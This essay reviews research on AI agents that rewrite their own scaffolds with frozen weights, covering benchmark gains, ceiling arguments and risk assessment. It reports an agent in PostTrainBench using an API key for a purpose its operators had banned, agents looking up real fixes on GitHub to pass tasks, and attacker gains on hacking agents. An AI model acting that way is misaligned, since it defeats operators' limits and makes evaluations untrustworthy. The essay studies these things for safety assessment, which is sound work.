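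Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) edits its scaffold during a task. It starts with only a shell and is asked after every step whether a new tool would help. Each tool it writes is a script it can run immediately. While working on library catalogue software, for instance, it wrote a script to print records from a specialised binary format in readable form. Tools aren't selected by benchmark score, and all of them are lost when the task ends, so Live-SWE-agent falls outside the definition of a self-rewriting agent given earlier. It would meet that definition if it saved useful tools for later tasks, as Xia and colleagues suggest.

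On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, letting agents write their own tools raised four models' scores by 3.2 to 4.8 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 70.6% to 75.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 74.2% to 77.4%. On a random subset of 50 tasks, Claude's gain was 14 points, nearly three times as large, so the many results in this field that rest on about 50 tasks call for caution. On the same subset, GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14%. It failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. An agent needs some skill to improve its own scaffold, and that skill has to come from the weights.

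Self-Harness gives the agent much less freedom. The model may edit only one configuration file, with slots for instructions, tools, sub-agents and rules about when to interrupt a run. It studies its failures on one set of tasks, and a second set stays hidden from it. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of tasks solved in the first and second sets, an edit passes the admission test when

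Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0

The edits that passed are small and specific. One added an instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible, and another interrupted it after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself. In its original scaffold, Qwen3.5 once wrote a required script, failed several times to modify it, deleted it and stopped. In the edited scaffold, a tool error triggered a warning to create any missing file at once, and the model recovered.

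Hangfan Zhang, Shuyue Hu and colleagues tested the method with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs), SWE-bench Verified, and AppWorld (work across several applications). The table shows the percentage of attempts on the hidden set that succeeded before and after applying the method.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
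| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The hidden tasks, which the researchers call "held-out", help decide which edits are kept, so they are not a clean test of whether the gains carry over. The admission test rejects any edit that lowers the score on either set of tasks, so improvement on both is partly built into the method. The sets are also small. The hidden set for Terminal-Bench has 21 tasks with two attempts at each, so MiniMax's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is nine more successes in 42 attempts.

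GLM-5's gain on AppWorld is too large to dismiss on these grounds. The AppWorld edits mostly made agents retrieve complete records from the applications and signal correctly that they had finished. GLM-5 was evidently already capable of most of these tasks, but the deliberately minimal starting scaffold had limited its performance.

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to build scaffolds from a seed program that could parse text and register tools but had no main loop and scored zero on every benchmark. The best builder, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 67.8 overall when it ran its own scaffolds, compared with 86.2 for a reference built by people. It beat the reference slightly at writing and clearly at data analysis, but scored 52.4% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the reference scored 92.2%.

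In a second stage, the models refined their scaffolds over ten rounds, with feedback from one set of visible tasks. Wu and colleagues then tested the scaffolds on held-out tasks, on which the models had never received feedback. This is a cleaner test than the one in Self-Harness. Qwen 3.7 Max gained 13.9 points on the visible tasks but only 1.4 on the held-out ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 13.4 and 3.2. Opus 4.8 had the smallest visible gain of the four models with published figures, 3.0 points, and the largest held-out gain, 4.4. The visible gain was thus a poor guide to how much a scaffold had improved on new tasks. The models also usually failed to stop at their best version, as only two of nine versions that they declared final matched the best held-out score they had reached.

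### Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3

The largest jump with a fixed model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out by playing. The score depends on finishing the games and on how few actions the player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scored 30.16% in July 2026, the highest of any model at that time. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, allows only minimal, generic prompts and no custom scaffold in these verified tests.

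Agentpedia, an online guide to agent software, reports that the same model scored 95.5% in Prime Agent, a scaffold from the company Prime Intellect. Prime Agent gives the model a Python session that stays open, where it can manage its context, tool calls and sub-agents through code. The scaffold can also revise supplementary prompts, memories, skills and sub-agent definitions based on experience. The median run scored 95.24%, so the result does not seem to depend on one lucky attempt.

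The verified score is from a semi-private set of games, while the 95.5% is from the public demonstration set, which is easier. Part of the 65-point gap is therefore due to the easier games rather than the scaffold.

Self-rewriting also probably explains little of the gain. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the same minimal scaffold that its customers use in ordinary products. NVIDIA reports 100% for Opus 5 in its own agent system, AVO. Both companies are advertising their products, but if an off-the-shelf scaffold does at least as well as one that can revise itself, most of the gain presumably comes from features they share, such as persistent memory and the ability to run code. The scoring rule may also help. It counts actions in the game, so a model that works out its moves in code before playing them isn't penalized for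 the extra computation.

ARC Prize has begun testing richer scaffolds itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize also ran the model in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it execute its own code in a sandbox. Such tests matter for safety assessments because a score from a plain scaffold can greatly understate what the same weights will do when a customer adds common tools.

### Independent measurements of scaffold effects

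Most of the results so far come from people who built the scaffold they were testing. Researchers who compare scaffolds they did not build get mixed results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analyses the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, finds large gaps between scaffolds that use the same model, well beyond the reported standard errors for most entries, but also finds that a stronger generation of models often adds more than 10% within one scaffold. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model, which moved them by 29.4.

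Liu and Han explain part of that 27.4-point spread. One scaffold in the comparison scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the apparent difference in scaffold quality may therefore come from how carefully each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. Most such comparisons also run each combination only once, although scores from ten runs of an identical agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points.

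In their own experiment, they ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and as a control reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. No scaffold consistently did best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though Claude Code has far more tools and much longer instructions.

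There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, because OpenCode does not continue a response that hits the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Costs differed more than scores did. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for the same work, while for others the difference was under 10%.

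Liu and Han also calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks will detect a true difference of 12 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks will detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Few of the self-rewriting experiments use nearly that many. Scores can also mislead when agents look up the answers. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the real repair from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

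Their null result comes from three finished scaffolds and from code repair, for which a capable model needs little more than a shell. The experiment did not test scaffolds that lack something essential, as the first ones in Self-Harness did, or tasks that require long memory. The scaffold's effect also varies with the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark on which weaker models depended more on their scaffold than stronger ones did. GPT-5-Nano's collapse in Live-SWE-agent fits this pattern, since a model that depends heavily on its scaffold can lose as much from a bad change as it gains from a good one.

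### Gains for the same money

A self-rewriting agent uses a great deal of computation before it reaches its final score. *Doc2Harness* notes that when researchers judge an evolved scaffold by its scores on later tasks, they cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the benefit of more search. A fair comparison would give the original agent the same amount of computation, either by running it many times in parallel or by having it refine its answer repeatedly.

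A group that ran this control on Terminal-Bench 2.1 reported on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that scaffold evolution did not consistently beat either parallel attempts or repeated refinement, whether or not the agents could see unit test results. When the group evolved the scaffold on one set of tasks and tested it on another, the gains were only marginal. The group does not conclude that scaffold evolution is useless, and suggests that some benchmarks may not be sensitive to scaffold design.

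Unequal computation would also weaken a comparison between models. If a small model with an evolved scaffold scores a point or two higher than a larger model with an ordinary one, the better scaffold may not have made up for the whole difference in weights by itself. Evolving a scaffold takes many trial runs, and the evolved scaffold may also make more model calls per task, so the small model's lead may partly reflect extra computation. The comparison also wouldn't show how well the larger model would do in the evolved scaffold. A lead that small could also be chance. When Liu and Han ran one unchanged agent twice on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, it scored 88.8% and then 87.0%.

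Matching costs matters less when assessing risk, because an attacker cares about what a given budget can achieve, whether through a cleverer scaffold or more attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Boyi Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level, using only 8 GPU-hours on H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres.

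Four of the methods in the study leave the weights frozen: making more attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, refining the prompt and refining the agent's workflow. A fifth, self-training, updates the weights using the model's own successful attempts. The headline figure describes what an attacker with all these options can achieve, so it does not isolate the effect of scaffold changes. Self-training requires a copy of the weights or a fine-tuning service, but an attacker could apply the other four methods to any model available through an ordinary commercial interface.

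## Whether the gains level off, and at what height

Most self-rewriting experiments stop when the budget runs out, so the final score doesn't show how much further the agent could have improved. In a short mathematical argument, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady progress towards it.

### A limit on total gains

Let V₀ be the agent's present quality score and η_t its expected gain in round t. If nothing the agent can produce scores above B, and no round makes the agent worse on average, then

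η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that scores 0.6 when the maximum is 0.9 can gain at most 0.3 over all its future rounds, so it can gain 0.05 or more in at most six of them. Because the total is limited, its gains must shrink towards zero if the rounds continue forever, and the agent must level off. Conversely, an agent that starts at V₀ and gains at least c in every round will pass any proposed maximum B after slightly more than (B − V₀)/c rounds. If the agent in the example gained 0.01 per round, it would pass 0.9 in round 31.

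The inequality limits the total gain but not when it occurs. The agent could gain nothing for 200 rounds and then 0.3 in one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they derive no rate, but they also write of "strict diminishing returns". That phrase is too strong, because a later gain can be larger than an earlier one.

They apply the result to the set of solutions the agent can reach. While that set stays fixed, B is the score of its best member. Their first assumption, M1, is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set without changing the weights W. Their second, M2, is that no scaffold the model can build yields a solution that scores above a final ceiling, V*(W). If both are true, an agent can level off, rewrite its scaffold and climb to a higher plateau repeatedly, until it reaches V*(W). A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the agent has reached its limit.

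An agent stuck on a flaky test, which passes or fails at random on the same code, may throw away a correct patch. Once it has written and saved a script that isolates tests, it can judge its patches reliably, although its weights are the same. Agents often have the tools to write such a script. For example, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open framework for testing models, includes an agent with a shell and Python in a sandbox.

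The example also shows that M1 is hard to define. The frozen model could have written that script in the first round, so the script did not enlarge the reachable set if that set includes everything the agent could do after building suitable tools. But if the set includes only what the agent can do with its current tools, almost any useful script enlarges it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled test for distinguishing ordinary reasoning from expansion.

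### What the ceiling leaves open

Nobody has measured M1 or M2. M2 is also nearly true by definition, since any set of scores between 0 and 1 has a least upper bound, for any model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reply that M2 is a substantive claim, because a scaffold with permission to retrain the model could exceed the ceiling. But such a scaffold changes W, so the weights are no longer frozen.

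Knowing that the ceiling V*(W) exists offers little reassurance without knowing how high it is, and the theory gives no way to calculate its height.

Benchmark scores stop at 100% for every system, including one that retrains itself, so a curve that flattens near the top is weak evidence that frozen weights limit the gains. Many quantities that matter for risk have no maximum of this kind, such as the number of software vulnerabilities an agent finds or the money it makes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that their theorem does not cover open-ended measures, but they still expect these to plateau for informal reasons, such as overfitting to a fixed set of tests.

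They also prove that picking the best answer from several frozen agents does not raise the ceiling above that of the best agent, but they define an agent's ceiling as its highest score on any task. Suppose one agent can solve only task A and another only task B. Each has a ceiling of 1, and so does the pair, but the pair solves both tasks. A team can therefore outperform its best member if something can recognise the right answers. Without such a check the team has to vote, and in their tests a majority of 30 agents failed 23 of 55 tasks. All 30 used models from one vendor, so their mistakes were probably more alike than those of a mixed team.

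### Four rounds of revision

To see whether real agents' gains level off, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave mini-swe-agent 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, and four rounds to fix each one. They used two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Between rounds, the agent received its last patch, that patch and a list of the target tests it still failed, or no information about its last attempt. They ran each model five times per task with each kind of feedback, for a total of 1,650 runs.

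After every round they ran the repository's tests and recorded the share that passed. Sonnet's average gains in best score so far were 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 over the three revisions. Each gain is about 0.43 times the one before. If that ratio held forever, the gains still to come would form a geometric series with the sum

0.029 × 0.43 / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.02

By this estimate, three revisions captured over 90% of the total possible gain from revision. Haiku's figures show that the estimate is very unreliable. Its gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033, so the ratio of each gain to the one before rose from 0.37 to 0.92. If the ratio stayed at 0.37, further revisions would add a total of 0.02, compared with 0.36 if it stayed at 0.92.

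The decline also has causes unrelated to a ceiling. The loop stopped once a task passed, so solved tasks added zeros to every later average, and the remaining tasks were harder. Counting only runs that could still improve removes the zeros but not the growing difficulty. Among those runs, the share that improved fell from 42% to 36% to 22% for Sonnet, as the number of such runs shrank from 113 to 49. For Haiku, the share fell from 16% to 7%, then rose to 9%.

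More importantly, the agent revised its patches but never its scaffold. These runs are therefore evidence about agents with fixed scaffolds and do not test M1.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The amount of code changed in each commit, or saved set of changes, was about 0.77 times the amount in the previous one. In 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, the factor was 0.86, a slower decline with the same shape. People can learn as they work, so a fixed reachable set is not needed to explain the pattern. Programmers may make the large changes first and polish afterwards.

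### Plateaus when the scaffold does change

Agents that do rewrite their scaffolds often level off too. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) shows a run with DeepSeek V4 Flash on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, that improved for a few rounds and then stayed flat through round 40.

However, gains can resume after a short plateau. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) followed 42 runs in which agents revised their skills. A new version became the best so far 55 times, and 38 of those came in the first four rounds. But of the 11 evolved skills that the procedure selected at the end, six first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. One run scored 81.0 in round 1, produced seven candidates that failed to beat that score, and then reached 82.0 in round 9.

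Progress can also reverse. *HarnessX* (2026) reports gains in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but in one of them Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14 points in round 7 and recovered only by round 9. Several edits of the same kind, each of which had passed the admission test, together caused the drop. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn about this kind of uneven progress, although here the jump was downwards.

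Small jumps and plateaus may just be noise. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) repeatedly tested agents without updating them. One DeepSeek agent scored 35.0%, 32.5%, 27.5% and then 45.0% on the same tasks. If someone had edited its scaffold before the last test, the 17.5-point rise would have looked like a result of the edit.

Even a genuine plateau need not be caused by the frozen weights. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling from the test that decides which edits to accept. A cautious test accepts an edit only if its gain on failed tasks exceeds the sum of the loss it might cause on solved tasks and the error in measuring both. If that sum is five points, no edit can pass once an agent scores 96%, because only four points are left to gain. Loosening the test would raise the ceiling without changing the model, but it would also admit more harmful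 edits.

Agents that retrain their models level off in a similar way. *Co-Harness* (2026) updates the weights and the scaffold together, and its average gain fell from 15.0 points in the first round to 5.4 in the second. Shrinking gains are therefore not evidence that frozen weights are limiting an agent.

Some gains build on one another. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second round of revising an agent's memory added to the gains of the first on 86 held-out tasks, but two rounds are too few to show acceleration. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that in limited settings some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has yet established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

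### Writing an update and using one

If V*(W) depends on the model, it matters which of the model's abilities determines it. A self-rewriting agent has to write good scaffold updates and then work well with them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these abilities by letting one model, called the evolver, write the updates for another.

The choice of evolver made little difference to the gains. Among the seven evolvers tested, the best and worst average gains differed by at most 3.1 points on any of the three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, which tests agents on tasks that call for reusable procedures, the smallest evolver, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, an agent had failed to filter a stream of records for a particular event. Both evolvers wrote it a skill with essentially the same steps,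 and the agent solved the task with either one.

The choice of agent mattered far more. The table shows each model's starting score and its largest gain, in percentage points, with any of three evolvers.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, start | Gain | SkillsBench, start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
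| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, models of middling ability gained most. Lin and colleagues explain the weak models' small gains with results from SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, against 96% for Opus. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, against 76% for Opus. Its adherence, scored from 0 to 1, also fell as it worked, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus went from 0.89 to 0.80.

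The pattern is less consistent than their summary suggests. On SkillsBench itself, Haiku gained the most, and Qwen3-32B gained exactly as much as Opus. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites other work in which the weakest model benefited most. Every figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the largest of three gains.

Still, updates of this kind can't close the large gaps between models. Qwen3-235B nearly doubled its SWE-bench score but ended at 40.0%, far below Opus's starting score. Opus's small gain is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a ceiling effect, because strong models have less left to gain. But Opus still failed a quarter of the tasks, and newer models have since solved about nine in ten with only a shell, so the benchmark left room for improvement. The missing ability may have had to come from the weights,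 or the evolvers may have needed more freedom. They could edit only skills on SWE-bench and SkillsBench, and only skills, prompts and memories on the third benchmark. The experiment did not test changes to tools or control code, which are the most likely to enlarge the reachable set.

These results are evidence against a runaway loop, which would require agents that are better at their tasks to also write better updates. This feedback is weak if models of very different ability write almost equally useful skills, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's result with an editor that never improved also suggests that it is weak. But writing a skill may be unusually easy. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which models designed their own improvement process as they ran. A strong model did better than the procedures people had designed, while a medium model did worse.

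A small model that anyone can download can apparently write useful skills for a much stronger one, so restricting the best models may do less to control self-rewriting than some people hope.

### Gains that disappear on other tasks

A scaffold's score may rise only because the scaffold has adapted to its practice tasks. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this by improving a scaffold on 120 legal tasks and then running it unchanged on three other benchmarks of office and professional work. Claude Opus 4.8, with frozen weights, did the tasks and proposed the edits to the scaffold.

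Their method, RRSI, restrains the search without putting any part of the scaffold off limits. The number of changes allowed in one proposal falls as the run goes on. A critic, another instance of the model, reads each proposal before testing and rejects any that contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. To measure noise, the researchers run the unchanged scaffold several times, and a candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than that noise. Extra computation also has to pay for itself. If a candidate raises the score by ΔS, which must exceed the noise for this rule to apply, and raises token use by a fraction ΔC, it can pass only when

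ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ ΔS

Here β₀ is the increase in cost allowed for a negligible gain, and β₁ is the additional increase allowed per point gained. Finally, the system marks for deletion any components that have stopped producing gains.

| Scaffold | Legal practice tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestrained rewriting | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
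| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Unrestrained rewriting produced the highest score on the practice tasks but almost no improvement on other benchmarks, at more than twice the original cost. Two of the four earlier methods that Xia and colleagues tried scored below the original scaffold on those other benchmarks. RRSI gained the least on the practice tasks and the most on the other benchmarks, where its largest gain on a single benchmark was 4.7 points.

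Even with RRSI, coding gains remained much smaller outside the benchmark used to improve the scaffold. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method added 14.1 points on that benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The finished scaffold also added much less to a smaller model and had a far lower ceiling with it. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 64.6% to 78.7%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only from 11.2% to 14.6%.

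*Raven* (2026) reports more favourable results. With a method called HarnessBank, a frozen Qwen3.6-27B improved on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks tested, though the gain on SWE-bench Verified, with only 26 test tasks, was not statistically convincing. The two findings are compatible if the unseen tasks resembled the practice tasks, because a scaffold adapted to one benchmark can help with new tasks from it and still be of little use on another.

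Shah and Kathrotia compared restricted and unrestricted rewriting on 60 bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They used 20 to develop the scaffolds and held out 40, half of them from a codebase the optimiser had not seen. The original scaffold was 142 lines of Python, allowed the model 12 turns and did not shorten old tool output. With this scaffold, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 2 of the 40 held-out bugs. Choosing the best of three attempts without access to the grading tests also gave 2.

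An optimiser that could rewrite everything at once raised the number of tasks solved to 17 of 40 (42.5%), largely by allowing 28 turns, and used about 452,000 tokens per task. A gated version, which changed one module at a time and had to pass a validation test and a cost limit, solved 16 (40.0%) with about 47,000 tokens per task. Its edits shortened old output and prevented the agent from finishing until it had changed the code and completed a successful test run. A version that could only add written rules did worse than the original. One rule was never to finish with an empty or untested patch, but the model still did so because no code enforced it.

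When Shah and Kathrotia moved the finished scaffolds to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, the unrestricted scaffold solved 12 bugs and the gated one solved 15. With 40 tasks, differences of one or three bugs could easily be chance, and the gated search had also used about four times as many trial runs. The tenfold difference in cost and the eightfold improvement over the original scaffold are much clearer. Three attempts with the original scaffold did not come close to matching that improvement, so in this case the frozen model had plenty of unused ability.

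Argon solved no more bugs in the gated scaffold than the weaker model had, so something other than ability was holding back its score, quite possibly the 12-turn limit. The optimiser had tried to raise that limit to 18, but the edit failed validation and exceeded the cost limit.

### Notes or weights

These experiments mostly help a model use knowledge it already has. People disagree about whether an agent could go on for years learning whole subjects through its notes. In the discussion under his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that it could not, because real understanding has to be in the weights.

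Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra or anything derived from it, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrices, which in turn depend on several other ideas. A person builds up this understanding over weeks as her brain changes. The model has to make sense of the page within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, which has a fixed number of layers. It can write notes, but Byrnes argues that at the next token it has to process them "with fresh eyes", just as it does the textbook.

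One respondent agreed that the models of the time would fail this test but doubted that the obstacle was permanent. Within one forward pass, information cannot travel from later layers back to earlier ones, but once the model writes a token, the last layer's result becomes input to the first. Training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, detect when one had failed and try another. The intermediate results stored for earlier text would then partly substitute for updated weights. The respondent conceded that this might be messy and very inefficient.

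Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the thought experiment. The toy transformers that could not learn to sort backwards from a prefix offer some support for his view, but they could not reason in writing or run code. He also cites reports that language models get confused by sufficiently original work, but those reports may not apply to newer models.

Others argue that most work does not require learning this deep. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It says that some models still bring up irrelevant notes but newer ones use memory better, and predicts that the approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The respondent to Byrnes similarly argues that in AI research, the main concepts are already in the training data and many improvements need few new ones.

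Much of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. Byrnes accepts that a model could follow a program's steps without understanding them, but dismisses this as trivial. It may be enough for a self-rewriting agent, which can store a library that inverts matrices and call it correctly with little grasp of the theory. If Byrnes is right, frozen weights limit an agent's ability to invent new fields more than its ability to use existing ones competently, and many serious risks, such as automated hacking, require only competent use. The dispute may also come to matter less in practice. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating weights during use may be closer than people assume, in which case developers might not keep the weights frozen.

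### The experiment that would test M1

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a test of whether scaffold changes enlarge the reachable set. Researchers would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn. The first would provide no tools, the second would let the model run tests, and the third would also let it search the code. The fourth would also let it write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. Every run would complete all its rounds, even if the model had already solved the task, which would remove both confounds in the earlier data.

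For each scaffold they would record the gain per round and the coverage (pass@k), the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Coverage stands in for the reachable set, which nobody can observe directly. If M1 is true, coverage should level off at a higher value when a scaffold adds new abilities, and only the tool-writing scaffold could show a plateau that rises during a run. If coverage is the same for all four scaffolds, these scaffold changes do not expand the reachable set. If gains decay the same way for all four, as they do in human programmers' sessions, ordinary editing habits would explain the levelling off.

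Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *HELIX* (2026) comes closest. It tested an original scaffold, called Pi, and 64 evolved candidates, giving each scaffold one attempt at each of 100 tasks. Pi solved 50 tasks and the best single scaffold solved 52, but together the 65 scaffolds solved 79. Only two of the evolved candidates beat Pi, and 23 solved nothing.

The 79 looks like strong support for M1, but it compares 65 attempts per task with one. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 65 is

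1 − 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48

Pi might therefore have solved many of the additional 29 tasks if the researchers had run it 65 times. That control would show how much of the increase came from the different scaffolds. It would also have to match the computation used, because an attempt with more tools can use far more tokens, in which case equal numbers of attempts would favour the richer scaffold. Even a positive result would not test the tool-writing case, because each HELIX scaffold stayed fixed while it worked on its tasks.

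## When the agent calls, swaps or trains other models

The ceiling V*(W) is defined for one model with weights W, but an agent may use several. When the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold on the Polyglot exercises, o3-mini attempted the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the scaffold. Nobody updated either model's weights, so both models were frozen. Freezing the whole system is a stricter condition, under which neither the agent nor its operator can add, replace or train any model the agent uses.

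Whether V*(W) still applies when the agent uses another model depends partly on how that model is counted. If it counts as a tool in the scaffold, V*(W) covers it by definition, but the ceiling is then at least as high as that of the best model the agent can reach, and W is a poor guide to it. If it counts as a separate model, the agent can exceed the first model's ceiling. Counting models separately is more useful for an audit because someone then has to list them.

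### Calling a stronger model

Suppose a small model could score at most 0.6 on a task with its best scaffold, and a larger model could score 0.9. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' result on picking the best of several answers implies that a scaffold that consults both models can reach 0.9. Freezing the small model's weights therefore no longer limits the agent's score to 0.6.

The stronger model can write the scaffold instead of working on the task itself. Shah and Kathrotia consider an outside coding model necessary when the agent's own model is small or specialised. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and revise the scaffold of gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights. On one task, sorting descriptions of Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges, scaffold edits alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. Some of that gain presumably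 came from Sonnet's knowledge, but how much is unknown because the experiment did not include a run in which gpt-oss-120b edited its own scaffold.

An agent may also use a model that its operator meant to keep off limits. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train small language models. For some tasks, they gave the agents an OpenAI access key for grading and explicitly banned any other use. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the ban in its reasoning. Around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it used the key to have GPT-4o mini write training examples. Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. GPT-4o mini is a weak model, so this call hardly extended what the agent could do, but the only safeguard against it was an instruction that the agent followed for only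 part of the run.

### Replacing the model and keeping the scaffold

Operators can move an agent to a newer model by changing a line of configuration, without changing its evolved scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested such swaps with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran two other models in it on 200 SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

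| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 seemed to lower the score by one point in the original scaffold, but raised it by 9.5 points in the evolved scaffold. An assessor who tested only the new model in the original scaffold (19.0%) and the old model in the evolved scaffold (50.0%) would have had no reason to expect the new model to score 59.5% in the evolved scaffold. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the 9.5-point gain could be partly luck, but the rise from 19.0% to 59.5% is too large for luck to explain.

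After the swap, the new model's ceiling replaces the old one's, and the new model starts with the scaffold that two weeks of search produced. How much this helps is hard to predict. The same scaffold added 40.5 points for Claude 3.7 and only 10 for o3-mini. Shah and Kathrotia explain that models differ in how they format tool calls and how closely they follow instructions, so a scaffold tuned for one often underperforms with another. An upgrade can therefore make an agent much stronger or slightly worse, and the operator has to test the new model with the scaffold to find out.

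### Training another model

Zhang and colleagues say the model inside their system limits it, and suggest letting the system rewrite a training script to produce a new model. They did not try this because training is expensive and would have complicated the experiment.

The Chinese law experiment included a very small case of this. While gpt-oss-120b was still frozen, the evolving scaffold came to rely on a support vector classifier, a simple statistical model that learned to recognise charges from short strings of characters. This gave the agent a second set of trained weights, and part of the rise to 50.0% came from training the classifier rather than from better use of the frozen model.

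PostTrainBench measures how well agents carry out post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent receives a target benchmark, internet access, ten hours on one H100 GPU and one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. It has to find its own data and write its own training code.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It wrote a training script that filtered out the benchmark's own questions. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and Gemma scored 28.7% on 150 test questions, up from zero before training. Two passes over 30,000 examples brought the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the GPU.

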